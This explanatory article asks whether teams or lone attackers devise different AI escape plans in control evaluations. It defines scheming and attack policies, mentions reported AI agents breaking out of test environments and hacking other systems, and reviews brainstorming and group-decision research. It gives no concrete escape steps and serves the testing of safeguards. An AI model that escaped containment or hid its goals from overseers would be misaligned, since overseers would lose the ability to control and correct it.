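# Do groups of human attackers devise different AI escape plans from individuals?

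## What would it mean for a group to devise a different escape plan?

An AI escape plan is a plan for an AI system to get out of its developer's containment or control. People also write such plans on the AI's behalf, to test whether the developer's safeguards would hold, and they can do this separately or together. A team might think of plans that no single person would, or it might talk itself out of them. Finding out requires defining both "different" and "from individuals", because researchers have compared groups with individuals in several ways that give opposite answers.

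A *red team* is a set of people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses before they do harm. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s for people modelling the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Despite the name, a red team can be one person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, defines red-teaming as a search for vulnerabilities by "dedicated individuals or teams". That definition treats individuals and teams as interchangeable, which is the assumption in question here.

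An AI is *scheming* if it pursues goals that conflict with human intentions and hides this from the people who oversee it. A *control evaluation* tests whether safeguards would hold if the AI were deliberately trying to defeat them. The AI under test may not be scheming, so the red team gives it an *attack policy*, a behaviour to follow that stands in for what a scheming AI would do. The test is only as hard as this policy, so if the red team misses the plan a real schemer would have chosen, the safeguards can pass the evaluation and fail later.

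The European Commission plans to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Newpost.gr (2026). A developer in that position with a budget for forty hours of skilled attackers' time has to decide whether to hire forty people to work alone for an hour each or ten teams of four to work together for an hour.

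### Five ways in which plans can differ

The simplest difference is in the **number** of distinct plans the attackers produce. This number depends on whether two plans that differ in one detail count as one or two, and whether plans that could never work count at all. A tester would rather know the *coverage*, the share of all workable plans that the attackers have found, but nobody knows how many workable plans there are except in invented examples.

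**Variety** is the number of different kinds of plan, and it can stay low while the total number of plans rises. One of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024 tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude and produced a public dataset of 38,961 attacks. Some participants, working under time pressure, kept probing the same area of risk because they could easily get harmful output there. Areas that take longer to attack can then go untested. Variety matters to defenders because fifty variants of one plan may need only one fix, while five unrelated plans probably need five.

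An attacker needs only one plan to work, so a third measure is the **quality of the best plan**, meaning how likely the strongest plan on the list is to succeed. This differs from average quality, which a group can raise just by discarding its weak ideas before handing in its list.

**Complexity** covers how many steps have to go right and how many kinds of expertise a plan draws on. Adding steps makes a plan more likely to fail, so complexity is not a sign of quality. If each step has a 90% chance of success and the steps are independent, a three-step plan works about 73% of the time and a ten-step plan about 35%. Complexity is still worth measuring because some plans may need knowledge that no single attacker has. If groups have an advantage, it could plausibly be in devising those plans.

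The last measure is **boldness**, meaning how much the attacker risks losing if the overseers catch it, compared with what it gains if they don't. Boldness depends mostly on which plan people choose, while the other measures concern which plans they invent. A team and a person working alone could write identical lists of plans and then choose different ones. Since a control evaluation has to settle on some attack policy, the choice may matter more than the list.

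There is no reason to expect these five to change together. A team might produce fewer but bolder plans than people working separately, and a tester would then learn almost nothing from a report that "the group did better."

### Better than whom?

The claim that a team of four found more plans than individuals did could mean that the team found more than its average member, more than its best member, or more than *pooled individuals*, which means the same number of people working separately, with their plans combined and duplicates removed. People often switch between these meanings.

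An invented example shows how much they differ. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev each spend an hour alone writing down plans for getting past the same safeguards. Four other people spend the same hour in one room as an *interacting group*, able to hear or read one another's ideas. All eight were assigned at random, so the two sets of people should be about equally able. The letters A to J stand for plans whose content is left unspecified. Plans A to D are all of one kind, E to H are of another, and I and J are each a kind of their own. A judge has scored every plan out of ten for its chance of success. Twelve workable plans exist, although in a real test nobody would know that.

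| | Plans found | Number | Kinds | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A, B, C, D | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | A, B, E | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chloe | A, C, F, G, H | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Dev | B, I | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Average of the four | – | 3.5 | 1.75 | 4 |
| Pooled individuals | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Interacting group | A, B, C, D, F, G, J | 7 | 3 | 6 |

Comparing the group with the average person is close to meaningless, because the group used four hours of human time and the average person used one. The group produced twice as many plans, but combining almost any four individuals' lists would also give more plans than a typical single list.

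The group still beats the best individual on number, seven to five. This comparison helps a developer who could hire one outstanding attacker decide whether to hire a team instead. But who counts as best depends on the measure. Chloe is the best of the four by number, while Dev is the best by quality, even though he wrote the shortest list. An organiser also can't tell who is best until everyone has finished.

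The group devises seven plans, or 58% coverage, while the pooled individuals devise nine, or 75%. The two sides are equal on variety, and the group's best plan is slightly worse. This is the comparison that isolates the effect of working together, because both sides have four people and one hour and differ only in whether the people could hear each other. Research on brainstorming has used it for decades. A jailbreak contest, in which entrants compete to make an AI model break its developer's rules, allows a related comparison between the whole crowd and its best member.

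Some of this is arithmetic and would hold whatever letters were in the table. A merged list can't be shorter than the longest list that went into it, so a group needs at least as many plans to beat the pool as to beat the best individual. On the quality of the best plan, the two standards are the same, because the strongest plan in the pool came from one of the individuals. However, somebody still has to recognise that plan I is the good one among the nine. A group may do this as it talks, whereas a pool leaves it to the organiser. A group could therefore be worse at finding plans but better at choosing among them, and a study that looked only at the lists would miss how well the group chose.

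The group found plan J, which none of the four separate people did, but the conversation may not have produced it. One member of the group may have had J in mind before anyone spoke, and another four people working apart might have come up with it too. Showing that talking produced J would take many groups and many sets of separate people, with J turning up reliably more often in the groups. Still, the two arrangements together found ten of the twelve plans, more than either found alone, so a group could be useful even if it found fewer plans than the separate people.

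Psychologists use the term *nominal group* for individuals who never communicate with each other and whose ideas are pooled. Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the *nominal group technique*, which is a way of running meetings. Participants write down ideas in silence, read them out in turn, discuss them and then vote. They are an interacting group, because they hear each other's ideas from the reading-out onwards and the chair encourages them to add new ones that the others have prompted. Anybody searching the literature for one term will keep finding the other, but a result that favours the meeting technique is not evidence for keeping people apart throughout.

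### Has anyone run the experiment?

A direct test would recruit people with relevant skills, randomly assign them to devise AI escape plans alone or in teams, give everyone the same time and instructions, and have judges score the plans without knowing whether an individual or a team wrote them. Searches found no such study, so all the evidence on the question is indirect.

Companies have run red-teaming exercises with lone crowdworkers and with teams of specialists, but comparing the results would not isolate the effect of working in a group, because the exercises differ in nearly everything else as well. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey found three kinds of red team in its six cases: handpicked experts, crowds, and language models that attack other models. The crowds worked under time limits and reached the model only through its ordinary interface. The experts had looser limits on time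 and computing power, and in some cases a version of the model without its safety guardrails. If the experts found subtler flaws, their expertise, extra time or access could explain it just as well as their teamwork. The survey's proposed questions for planning an exercise cover team members' expertise, diversity, likely blind spots and incentives, but not whether members will see each other's ideas.

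The wording of the task can affect the outcome. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers and 190 were automated. They then had a single language model do all the attacking in an experiment, changing only its instructions. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human attackers and rewrote each for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. Each version produced 100 attacks on each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely did better than those in between. Including examples was associated with a higher *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that worked, while defining the harm was associated with a lower one.

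The attacker in that experiment was a machine, so the results cannot show how people would respond. The experiment also held fixed the features of an exercise that come closest to teamwork, such as how the roles are split and whether everyone works at the same time. Still, it is a good reason to distrust casual comparisons between individuals and teams. If a change of wording can move the results when the attacker stays the same, then a contest for individuals and a contest for teams, each with its own rulebook, could produce different results for reasons unrelated to teamwork. The time allowed could also produce a difference by itself, since the exercises in the review ran from thirty minutes to two weeks.

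In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the practice has narrowed to hunting for flaws in individual models, and that doing it properly takes "multifunctional teams" able to examine the wider system of models, users and surroundings. They draw on experience in cybersecurity and on systems theory, and their advice may well be right. But it does not separate mixed skills from conversation, as the example above does. An engineer, a psychologist and a security specialist who never meet still have mixed skills, and a researcher can pool their lists. An argument for mixed skills does not show whether they would do better in the same room.

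A last difficulty is that much of the public data on human attackers comes from prompts, whereas an escape plan would often involve attacking the software around the model. After the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention, CSET (2024), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a language model by typing prompts into it. Attacking the model and its surrounding software is a separate activity that requires different expertise, and CSET's view is that neither kind of test can replace the other. Studies of attacks on AI therefore don't always involve a task similar to planning an escape, and they rarely use random assignment. Experiments on group creativity do use random assignment, but their participants were not trying to get past safeguards.

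## Do people produce more varied ideas together or apart?

Most experimental evidence on how groups invent ideas concerns *brainstorming*, a way of running meetings that the American advertising executive Alex Osborn introduced in 1939. Participants follow four rules: produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve on each other's suggestions, and leave criticism until later. In 1957 Osborn claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. If that were right, a developer who wanted a long list of AI escape plans should have its attackers brainstorm together.

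Taylor, Berry and Block were the first to test the claim, in 1958, as Diehl and Stroebe (1987) recount in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*. Twelve groups of four men and another 48 men working alone worked on the same three problems under Osborn's brainstorming rules. The researchers then sorted the 48 individuals at random into sets of four and pooled each set's ideas. The pooled individuals produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the groups.

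The result has held up well. Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 experiments of this kind, and pooled individuals produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all of which used pairs, found no difference. Miller (2009) had 105 groups of students repeat the comparison as a classroom exercise, and pooled individuals again produced considerably more ideas. Blomstrom's 2000 doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Training on Brainstorming*, found the same advantage and cites several reviews that agree, including a 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas. The loss is greater in larger groups. Yet in surveys that Blomstrom describes, participants expected to have more ideas, and more creative ones, in a group. A red team's impression that its meeting went well is therefore weak evidence that it did.

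The evidence on quality is less clear. In all six studies in Diehl and Stroebe's list that added up the quality scores of every idea, pooled individuals scored higher than groups, but a longer list gets a higher total almost automatically. Other measures, such as average quality, showed no consistent pattern. In Diehl and Stroebe's own first experiment, ideas from groups and pooled individuals were about equally original and feasible on average, and the number of good ideas correlated with the total number of ideas (0.82). These results suggest that talking together reduces the number of ideas without improving their average quality.

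### Why groups lose ideas

Researchers had three main explanations for why groups do worse. *Production blocking* is the loss of ideas because only one person can speak at a time. *Evaluation apprehension* is the fear of judgement that makes people keep back ideas others might think stupid or offensive. *Free riding* is the temptation to let others do the work when nobody will know who contributed what. All three would produce the same result, so repeating the comparison could not show which was responsible. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate them.

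The researchers first tested whether free riding explained the gap. Forty-eight schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers", either alone or in groups of four. Half were told that each person's output would be assessed, and the other half that only the combined output of four people would be. If free riding explained the gap, individual assessment should have closed it. It raised the groups' average from 24 ideas to 32, but it also raised the average for four boys working alone, with their ideas pooled, from 65 to 84. Whether people worked together or apart accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of ideas, and the kind of assessment for only 8%.

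Fear of judgement can reduce the number of ideas people produce. Students working alone produced about 63 ideas for improving life in the suburbs when nobody was judging them, 31 when they thought judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and 37 when they expected other students to watch a recording. This doesn't show that fear explains why groups do worse. Diehl and Stroebe reasoned that if group members already feared each other's judgement, adding outside judges should hurt them less than it hurt people working alone. They found no reliable difference, but the test was weak, with only two sets of four people in each condition. However, a 1992 thesis, *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming*, is consistent with their result. Among 171 students in groups of three, blocking reduced the number of ideas and outside evaluation did not.

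Nobody can remove blocking from an ordinary conversation, so in their last experiment Diehl and Stroebe imposed it on people in separate rooms. Each room had a microphone and four lights, one for each participant. A participant's light came on in every room while that person was speaking. In some conditions participants could speak only when all the lights were off, while in another they could ignore the lights. The topic was how to reduce unemployment in Germany.

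| Arrangement of four people | Had to wait for others to finish | Heard the others | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Ordinary individual sessions | No | No | 106 |

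People who had to wait produced roughly half as many ideas, even when they couldn't hear the others. The differences among the three arrangements with waiting were not statistically reliable, so hearing the others made no clear difference.

Talk filled only 73% of the session in the groups that met in one room, so a shortage of speaking time doesn't explain this. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once, so somebody waiting to voice one idea has trouble developing the next. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review chapter, reports that later research supported a version of this account, in which blocking interferes with thinking.

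Mullen and colleagues, however, inferred from their meta-analysis that social causes mattered more than taking turns, because the loss was greater when an experimenter was in the room and when participants spoke their ideas into a recorder instead of writing them down. Diehl and Stroebe's experiment seems the better evidence, since they changed the waiting rule directly, while a meta-analysis compares studies that may differ in other ways. But they promised all participants individual assessment, so their experiment can't rule out some free riding in groups that lack such a promise.

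Diehl and Stroebe describe two earlier experiments that are relevant to assembling a red team. In one, groups produced the fewest ideas when each member believed that all the others had experience of such groups, and the most when members were told nothing about experience. Members who believed they were among experts also reported feeling more inhibited, although they may have produced less because they thought their own efforts were unnecessary. In the other experiment, people listed uses for an object and put their ideas anonymously into a shared box. They produced more ideas when they believed that each person had a different object. Both effects could reduce the number of ideas that specialists produce when they all attack the same safeguard.

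### Variety

A shorter list could still cover more kinds of idea. *Improving the Creativity of Organizational Work Groups* (Thompson, 2003) describes three measures that the psychologist J. P. Guilford used to score creativity: *fluency*, the number of ideas; *flexibility*, the number of different kinds; and *originality*, how unusual they are. Someone who lists ten ways to use a brick as a weight scores high on fluency but low on flexibility. Most brainstorming experiments measured only fluency.

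Groups can also lose flexibility through what psychologists call *fixation*, in which a first idea, often a familiar one, keeps people from thinking of different ones. Nicholas Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, found that people who exchanged ideas in a group explored fewer areas of the topic. It also found, under more controlled conditions, that people's ideas conformed to those others had suggested.

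Mequoda's *Think Individually First, Then Brainstorm* summarises one experiment from this work, which Kohn and Steven Smith published in 2011. The researchers paired each participant with a chat partner who secretly worked for them and sent between one and twenty typical ideas from the most common categories. Participants who saw many of these ideas then covered fewer categories, and their own ideas were less novel. They produced about as many ideas as the others, but went deeper into the categories they had seen.

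Everyone in this experiment could type at any time, so turn-taking cannot have caused the narrowing. Groups can therefore produce fewer ideas for one reason and less varied ideas for another, and fixing one problem may not fix the other. A team of attackers sharing a document would avoid most of the blocking, but they might still fill the document with variations on whatever the first contributor wrote, and counting the entries would not reveal this.

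Fixation may be fairly easy to relieve, though. In another of Kohn and Smith's experiments, taking a break to do a five-minute unrelated task ended it. The planted ideas were also deliberately ordinary, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people saw a partner's strange ideas first.

In *Does Collaboration Improve or Impair the Performance in a Divergent Problem-Solving Task?*, Maiborn, Pavliuchik and Knoblich cite a 2026 experiment on problems with one correct solution, in which both members of a pair sometimes got stuck on an idea that one of them had raised. They plan to test whether the same happens when pairs list unusual uses for ten everyday objects, and will use software to score how far apart the ideas are in meaning. Such scores could also help with attack plans, since judges may disagree about whether two plans belong to the same category.

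### When other people's ideas help

*Electronic brainstorming* addresses blocking by letting everybody type at once. The ideas appear on a shared screen, often without names. Typed groups produce more and better ideas than groups that talk. *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming* (Dennis and Williams, 2008), a meta-analysis of 21 articles, defines production blocking as a drawback of taking turns in spoken sessions. Typing should help large groups most, because each person added to a meeting makes the others wait longer to speak, while people at keyboards can keep typing and read the new person's ideas when they like. But pooled individuals also outperform groups that talk, so a harder test is whether a typed group thinks of things that the same number of people typing separately would not.

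Participants can also exchange ideas on paper without waiting to speak. Each person writes down an idea, passes the sheet on and adds to whatever they receive. But a conventional idea at the top of a sheet may steer everyone who reads it, much as Kohn and Smith's planted ideas did.

Defenders of brainstorming argue that the standard experiments were unfair to it. According to a review of 50 studies discussed by Blomstrom, Osborn meant the method for trained groups with a leader, working on real problems that mattered to them. Only seven of the studies gave participants at least half an hour of training, and 45 used college students. Blomstrom tested part of this objection by giving some participants about seven minutes of training and others about fifteen. Both groups and individuals produced more ideas after training, and longer training helped groups more than shorter training did. But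 the pooled ideas of individuals still outnumbered those of groups, with no difference in quality.

A skilled leader may help more. In a 1996 experiment that Blomstrom describes, individuals whose ideas were pooled and groups with highly trained facilitators both produced more ideas than any other arrangement. The facilitated groups outproduced the other groups particularly in the last 15 to 20 minutes, when people without a facilitator might have given up. So talking together doesn't always make people produce fewer ideas, but in this experiment groups needed a trained facilitator to avoid that loss.

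Groups seem to do even better when they have existing ideas to work with. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* reports that other people's ideas can stimulate new ones. The magazine The Psychologist described an experiment by Kohn, Paulus and Choi (2011) in which participants combined existing ideas into new ones, either alone or in groups. When the existing ideas were rare, judges rated the groups' combinations as more novel and more feasible than those of people working alone. When the ideas were common, the groups' combinations scored higher for impact. This fits Thompson's view that individuals are better at divergent thinking, which opens up possibilities, and teams at convergent thinking, which narrows and develops them. It suggests that a meeting to plan an attack might be more useful after people have found some unusual ideas than before.

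### Working alone first

Osborn himself recommended something like this in 1963, when he called the ideal method a "triple attack" (quoted in Blomstrom), in which people think alone, then brainstorm as a group, then think alone again. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) tested the first two steps in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, and argued that earlier researchers had measured the wrong thing. A company looking for a new product would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 decent ones, because it will develop only the best, and attackers are in much the same position.

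Their argument treats the quality of each idea as a random draw. If *F*(*z*) is the chance that a single idea scores no higher than *z*, and the draws are independent, the chance that the best of *n* ideas scores no higher than *z* is *F*(*z*)ⁿ. That chance shrinks as *n* grows, so a longer list tends to have a better best idea even when the average idea is no better. If 2% of ideas are outstanding, a list of 12 has about a 22% chance of containing at least one, and a list of 28 has about a 43% chance.

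A higher average quality also helps, and a wider spread usually does too, because the group can discard the bad ideas. The fourth factor is whether the group can tell which idea is best. The formula also shows why fixation matters. Twenty-eight variations on one plan are not independent draws, and if their shared assumption is wrong, they may all fail.

In the experiment, 44 students from a product design course invented products for the student market in groups of four. Everyone tried two arrangements, on different problems. In one, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, called the hybrid, members worked alone for 10 minutes and together for 20. Each group then chose its five best ideas. A panel of business students scored the commercial value of every idea from one to ten, and a separate panel of potential customers used the same scale to score how likely they were to buy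 the product.

| | Together throughout | Alone, then together |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 11.8 | 28.5 |
| Average idea: business value | 4.52 | 4.79 |
| Average idea: customers' interest | 4.58 | 4.93 |
| Best five ideas produced: business value | 5.18 | 6.03 |
| Best five ideas produced: customers' interest | 5.30 | 6.20 |
| Five ideas the group chose: business value | 4.77 | 4.63 |
| Five ideas the group chose: customers' interest | 4.63 | 4.95 |

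Groups whose members started alone produced more than twice as many ideas as the teams, and their top five were clearly better. These hybrid groups lost most of that advantage when they chose among their ideas. Their chosen ideas scored about the same as their average idea, which is about what picking at random would have achieved, and did not differ reliably from the teams' choices in business value. The rankings people gave their own ideas before meeting predicted the panels' scores better than the rankings either kind of group agreed on. The teams did not make up for their shorter lists by choosing well, so these results give little support to Thompson's claim that teams are good at narrowing things down.

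Girotra and colleagues also checked whether ideas improved as people built on them, by scoring how much each idea had in common with the one before. Consecutive ideas were more alike in teams, which is consistent with fixation. Ideas that built on earlier ones were no better, and they were worse on one of the two quality measures.

This study had only 22 group sessions, and an earlier version of the research reached the opposite conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* reported that working as a team for the same amount of time "significantly outperforms" the hybrid on the best ideas. The newer study supports starting alone, but because nobody in it worked alone for the full 30 minutes, it cannot show that the 20 minutes of conversation added anything that another 20 minutes of working alone would not have.

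### From product ideas to attack plans

These tasks lasted between 12 and 30 minutes, and production blocking depends on such short time limits. Members of a red team that works for two weeks have evenings, separate desks and written notes, so they rarely have to hold back an idea until a colleague stops talking. The twofold gap in Taylor, Berry and Block's experiment is therefore a poor estimate of what a long exercise would lose by using teams, though it is a better guide to a one-hour planning meeting.

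Free riding could become more serious. Diehl and Stroebe explained its small effect partly by how little effort it takes to suggest an idea about unemployment when one has to sit in the laboratory anyway. The temptation to leave work to others should grow with the effort involved, and working out whether a plan against real safeguards is feasible could take days. Long exercises could reduce fixation by allowing plenty of breaks, or prolong it if attackers keep reading each other's notes.

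Attackers may have more to teach each other than students asked about unemployment or dormitory furniture, who mostly know the same things. Girotra and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Kavadias and Sommer, which suggests that groups may do badly in the laboratory because the problems are simple, and that the diversity of the group matters too. An attack plan also has to fit how the system works, which rules out most of what a brainstorming group would write down. McGlynn, McGurk and colleagues (2004), in *Brainstorming and task performance in groups constrained by evidence*, found that the lead of pooled individuals over groups shrank as the evidence ruled out more ideas. The brainstorming results therefore apply best to the start of planning, when attackers are listing approaches they have not yet checked.

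None of the experiments above asked people to invent deliberately harmful ideas, which psychologists call *malevolent creativity*. The closest was in Diehl and Stroebe's work on fear of judgement, where some students had to suggest ways to reduce the number of guest workers or to increase economic growth. Students at the time mostly rejected these aims and expected their friends to reject them too. Students working alone and unobserved averaged about 39 ideas on these topics and 54 on uncontroversial ones, although the difference across the whole experiment was only marginally significant. Those who were judged produced fewer ideas on both kinds of topic. Members of a red team have permission to think of harmful things, which may make them less inhibited, but in a meeting they still have to say them in front of colleagues.

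## When does a team reach a plan that none of its members would have found?

The losses in brainstorming don't settle whether groups are worse at planning, because planning differs from brainstorming in two ways that could help groups. First, each brainstormed idea counts on its own, whereas the parts of a plan have to fit together, so a good first step is worthless if it rules out the second. One member may know something that another member's half-finished plan lacks. Second, judges can only rate an idea for improving the suburbs, but people can check a plan, at least in part, by trying a step or pointing out a contradiction. A member who spots a mistake may therefore be able to prove it.

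### What more people achieve without talking

A team of four will solve more problems than one person simply because it has four chances to include somebody who can solve them. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, put this into a formula. If each person has probability *p* of solving a problem alone, and people succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* separate people solves it is

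1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one person fails, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* fail. If 20% of people can solve a problem, at least one of four people working separately will solve it 59% of the time. A team of four that solves it 59% of the time has therefore gained nothing from talking, even though it does about three times as well as the average person.

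Lorge and Solomon applied the formula to a 1932 experiment by M. E. Shaw, which social scientists often cited as evidence that groups solve problems better than individuals. Shaw gave three puzzles to five groups of four students and to 21 students working alone. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives had to cross a river in a boat that held three people, and no wife could be with another man unless her husband was there.

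| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Formula's figure for four separate people | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 46% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 0% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Stack of discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 33% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Having four people in a group explains most of the groups' advantage on the first and third puzzles. It can't explain their advantage on the second, which none of the 21 people solved, although a few percent of people might still be able to solve it. Five groups are too few to conclude much more.

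The groups still did better than the formula predicted on all three puzzles, and Lorge and Solomon offered an explanation that doesn't depend on creativity. A group can solve a puzzle that has several stages if every stage has a member who can do it, even if no member can do them all. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move of the husbands puzzle wrong, while none of the groups did. In Lorge and Solomon's example of a two-stage puzzle, 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. Groups of four that pool their abilities would then succeed 61% of the time, close to the 60% in Shaw's experiment. Lorge and Solomon chose those percentages to fit, so the match shows only that pooling could explain the result.

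### Plans that need several pieces

Suppose an attack plan needs three pieces of knowledge, and each person has each piece with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The probability that a given person has all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If four people work separately, the probability that at least one of them has all three is 1 − (1 − 0.027)⁴, or about 10%.

A team of four that pools its knowledge perfectly needs each piece to be known by at least one member. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, for a given piece, and 0.76³, or about 44%, for all three. About 21 people working separately would be needed to match that.

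| Pieces the plan needs | Four separate people | Team of four that pools perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 31% | 58% |
| 3 | 10% | 44% |
| 5 | 1% | 25% |

If a plan needs only one piece, any member who has that piece can find the plan alone, so the team gains nothing. Each extra piece lowers the team's chance of success but increases its relative advantage over individuals. A contest full of one-piece problems could therefore show no benefit from teamwork, even if the same people would gain a lot from it on problems that need several pieces.

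The size of the advantage depends on how knowledge is spread. If anyone who knows one of the three pieces knows them all, perhaps because one university course teaches them together, the team's advantage disappears. At the other extreme, three specialists who each know a different piece can complete the plan only as a team, which is a reason for members of hacking teams to specialise.

The advantage also comes from combining knowledge, which doesn't always require a conversation. If four attackers working separately handed in everything they had noticed, including fragments that led nowhere, an organiser might be able to assemble the plan from their notes. Collecting only finished plans would leave those fragments out.

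Experimental evidence supports the idea that complexity matters. Abdullah Almaatouq, Duncan Watts and colleagues defined a task's complexity by how many parts it has and how those parts depend on each other. They tested 1,200 people on similar tasks of varying complexity, then randomly assigned them to work in groups or alone. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary of their paper, *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals on complex tasks, but not on simple ones. However, greater efficiency doesn't show that a team found something nobody could have found alone.

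### Groups that beat their best member

The clearest cases of groups beating the best of an equal number of individuals come from code-breaking puzzles. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin and colleagues, 2006), participants had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers. On each trial, they proposed an equation in letters and received the answer in letters, then proposed a hypothesis about the code and learned whether it was right. They tried to crack the code in as few trials as possible, so the most useful equations were those that revealed a lot at once.

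In one experiment, groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. Because only the fastest solution counts here, a group that beats the best individual also beats the whole pool of individuals. The 760 students in the experiment also included pairs, which did no better than two people working alone, according to Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals*. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three outperformed both pairs and the best of the separate individuals on code-breaking arithmetic.

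Being able to check answers doesn't guarantee this result. In an earlier experiment, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (*Collective Versus Individual Induction*, 1991) had people try to work out a hidden rule from examples. Groups of four proposed the correct rule about as often as the second-best of four individuals. They did better at avoiding rules that the evidence had already ruled out, matching the best individual. A tester who pooled the four individuals' answers would have done at least as well as one who had them work as a group.

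An attack plan is only partly like a code to crack. Attackers can often test a single step on a copy of the system, and a member who has done so can convince the others that it works. But they have to judge whether a human overseer would notice the whole plan. Groups in Girotra and colleagues' product experiment also had no way of proving who was right, and they were bad at picking their best ideas.

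### Facts that only one person mentions

The 44% in the example is based on the assumption that every member shares everything useful they know. Psychologists have tested this assumption with *hidden profiles*, problems in which the group's combined information shows which option is best, but each member's own information favors another option.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight attractive features against four each for B and C. In some groups every member read everything, while in the others each member read only two of A's attractive features but all four unattractive ones. Together, the four members still had all eight attractive features, and the experimenters had warned them that others might have different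 information.

Of the 18 groups in which everybody had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups in which the information was split among members. Discussion didn't correct the members' first impressions when the information was split. The share of people who preferred A fell slightly after they talked, from 25% to 20% in one version of the split and from 21% to 17% in the other. The seven groups with split information that chose A all happened to include at least two people who had favoured it from the start.

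Stasser and Titus offered two reasons. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact that several members know has more chances to come up. By Lorge and Solomon's formula, if each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. The problem is worse for a plan whose pieces are split among members, because every piece has to come up. If three members each hold one piece and each mentions it 80% of the time, all three pieces come up in only 51% of meetings.

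Shared preferences and payment for good decisions don't seem to be enough to solve this. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave members both, and most groups still chose the worse option. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts they all knew, but only how much they discussed facts known to one person affected the quality of their decisions.

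It may help if members know each other. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (*Group composition and decision making*) asked groups to identify the suspect in a case. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When some members held critical clues that the others lacked, groups in which at least two people knew each other did best. A red team of outside specialists who have just met has plenty of knowledge to share but may be poor at sharing it.

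Stasser and Titus limited their account to judgements with no provable answer, so the problem is probably smaller for steps that attackers can test. But a team has to choose which approach to work on before it can test much, and that choice closely resembles the choice among the candidates. Someone who knows an odd fact about one component may keep quiet while the others discuss an approach they have all read about.

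### Starting from different answers

Groups sometimes reach an answer that no member had at the start. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, analysed 500 online groups of two to five people working on a logic puzzle. Four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the vowel and the even number, but the right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because a vowel behind the odd number would break the rule.

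Everybody answered the puzzle alone, discussed it in a text chat and then answered again. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 44% of the groups where at least one person ended up with the correct answer, nobody had started with it, so people in those groups can't have just copied a member who already had the answer.

Groups improved more when their members started with a larger number of different answers, whether or not one of those answers was correct. Group size did not help predict improvement once the researchers accounted for the number of different starting answers. Groups also discussed a wider range of answers when members asked each other for reasons more often.

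These are associations, as Karadzhov and colleagues point out. Varied answers may help a discussion succeed, but a successful discussion may also produce varied answers. Everyone in the data also had a second try after a discussion, so we can't tell how many people would have corrected themselves by thinking again alone. The 44% is therefore an upper limit on how often discussion produced an answer that members would not have reached alone.

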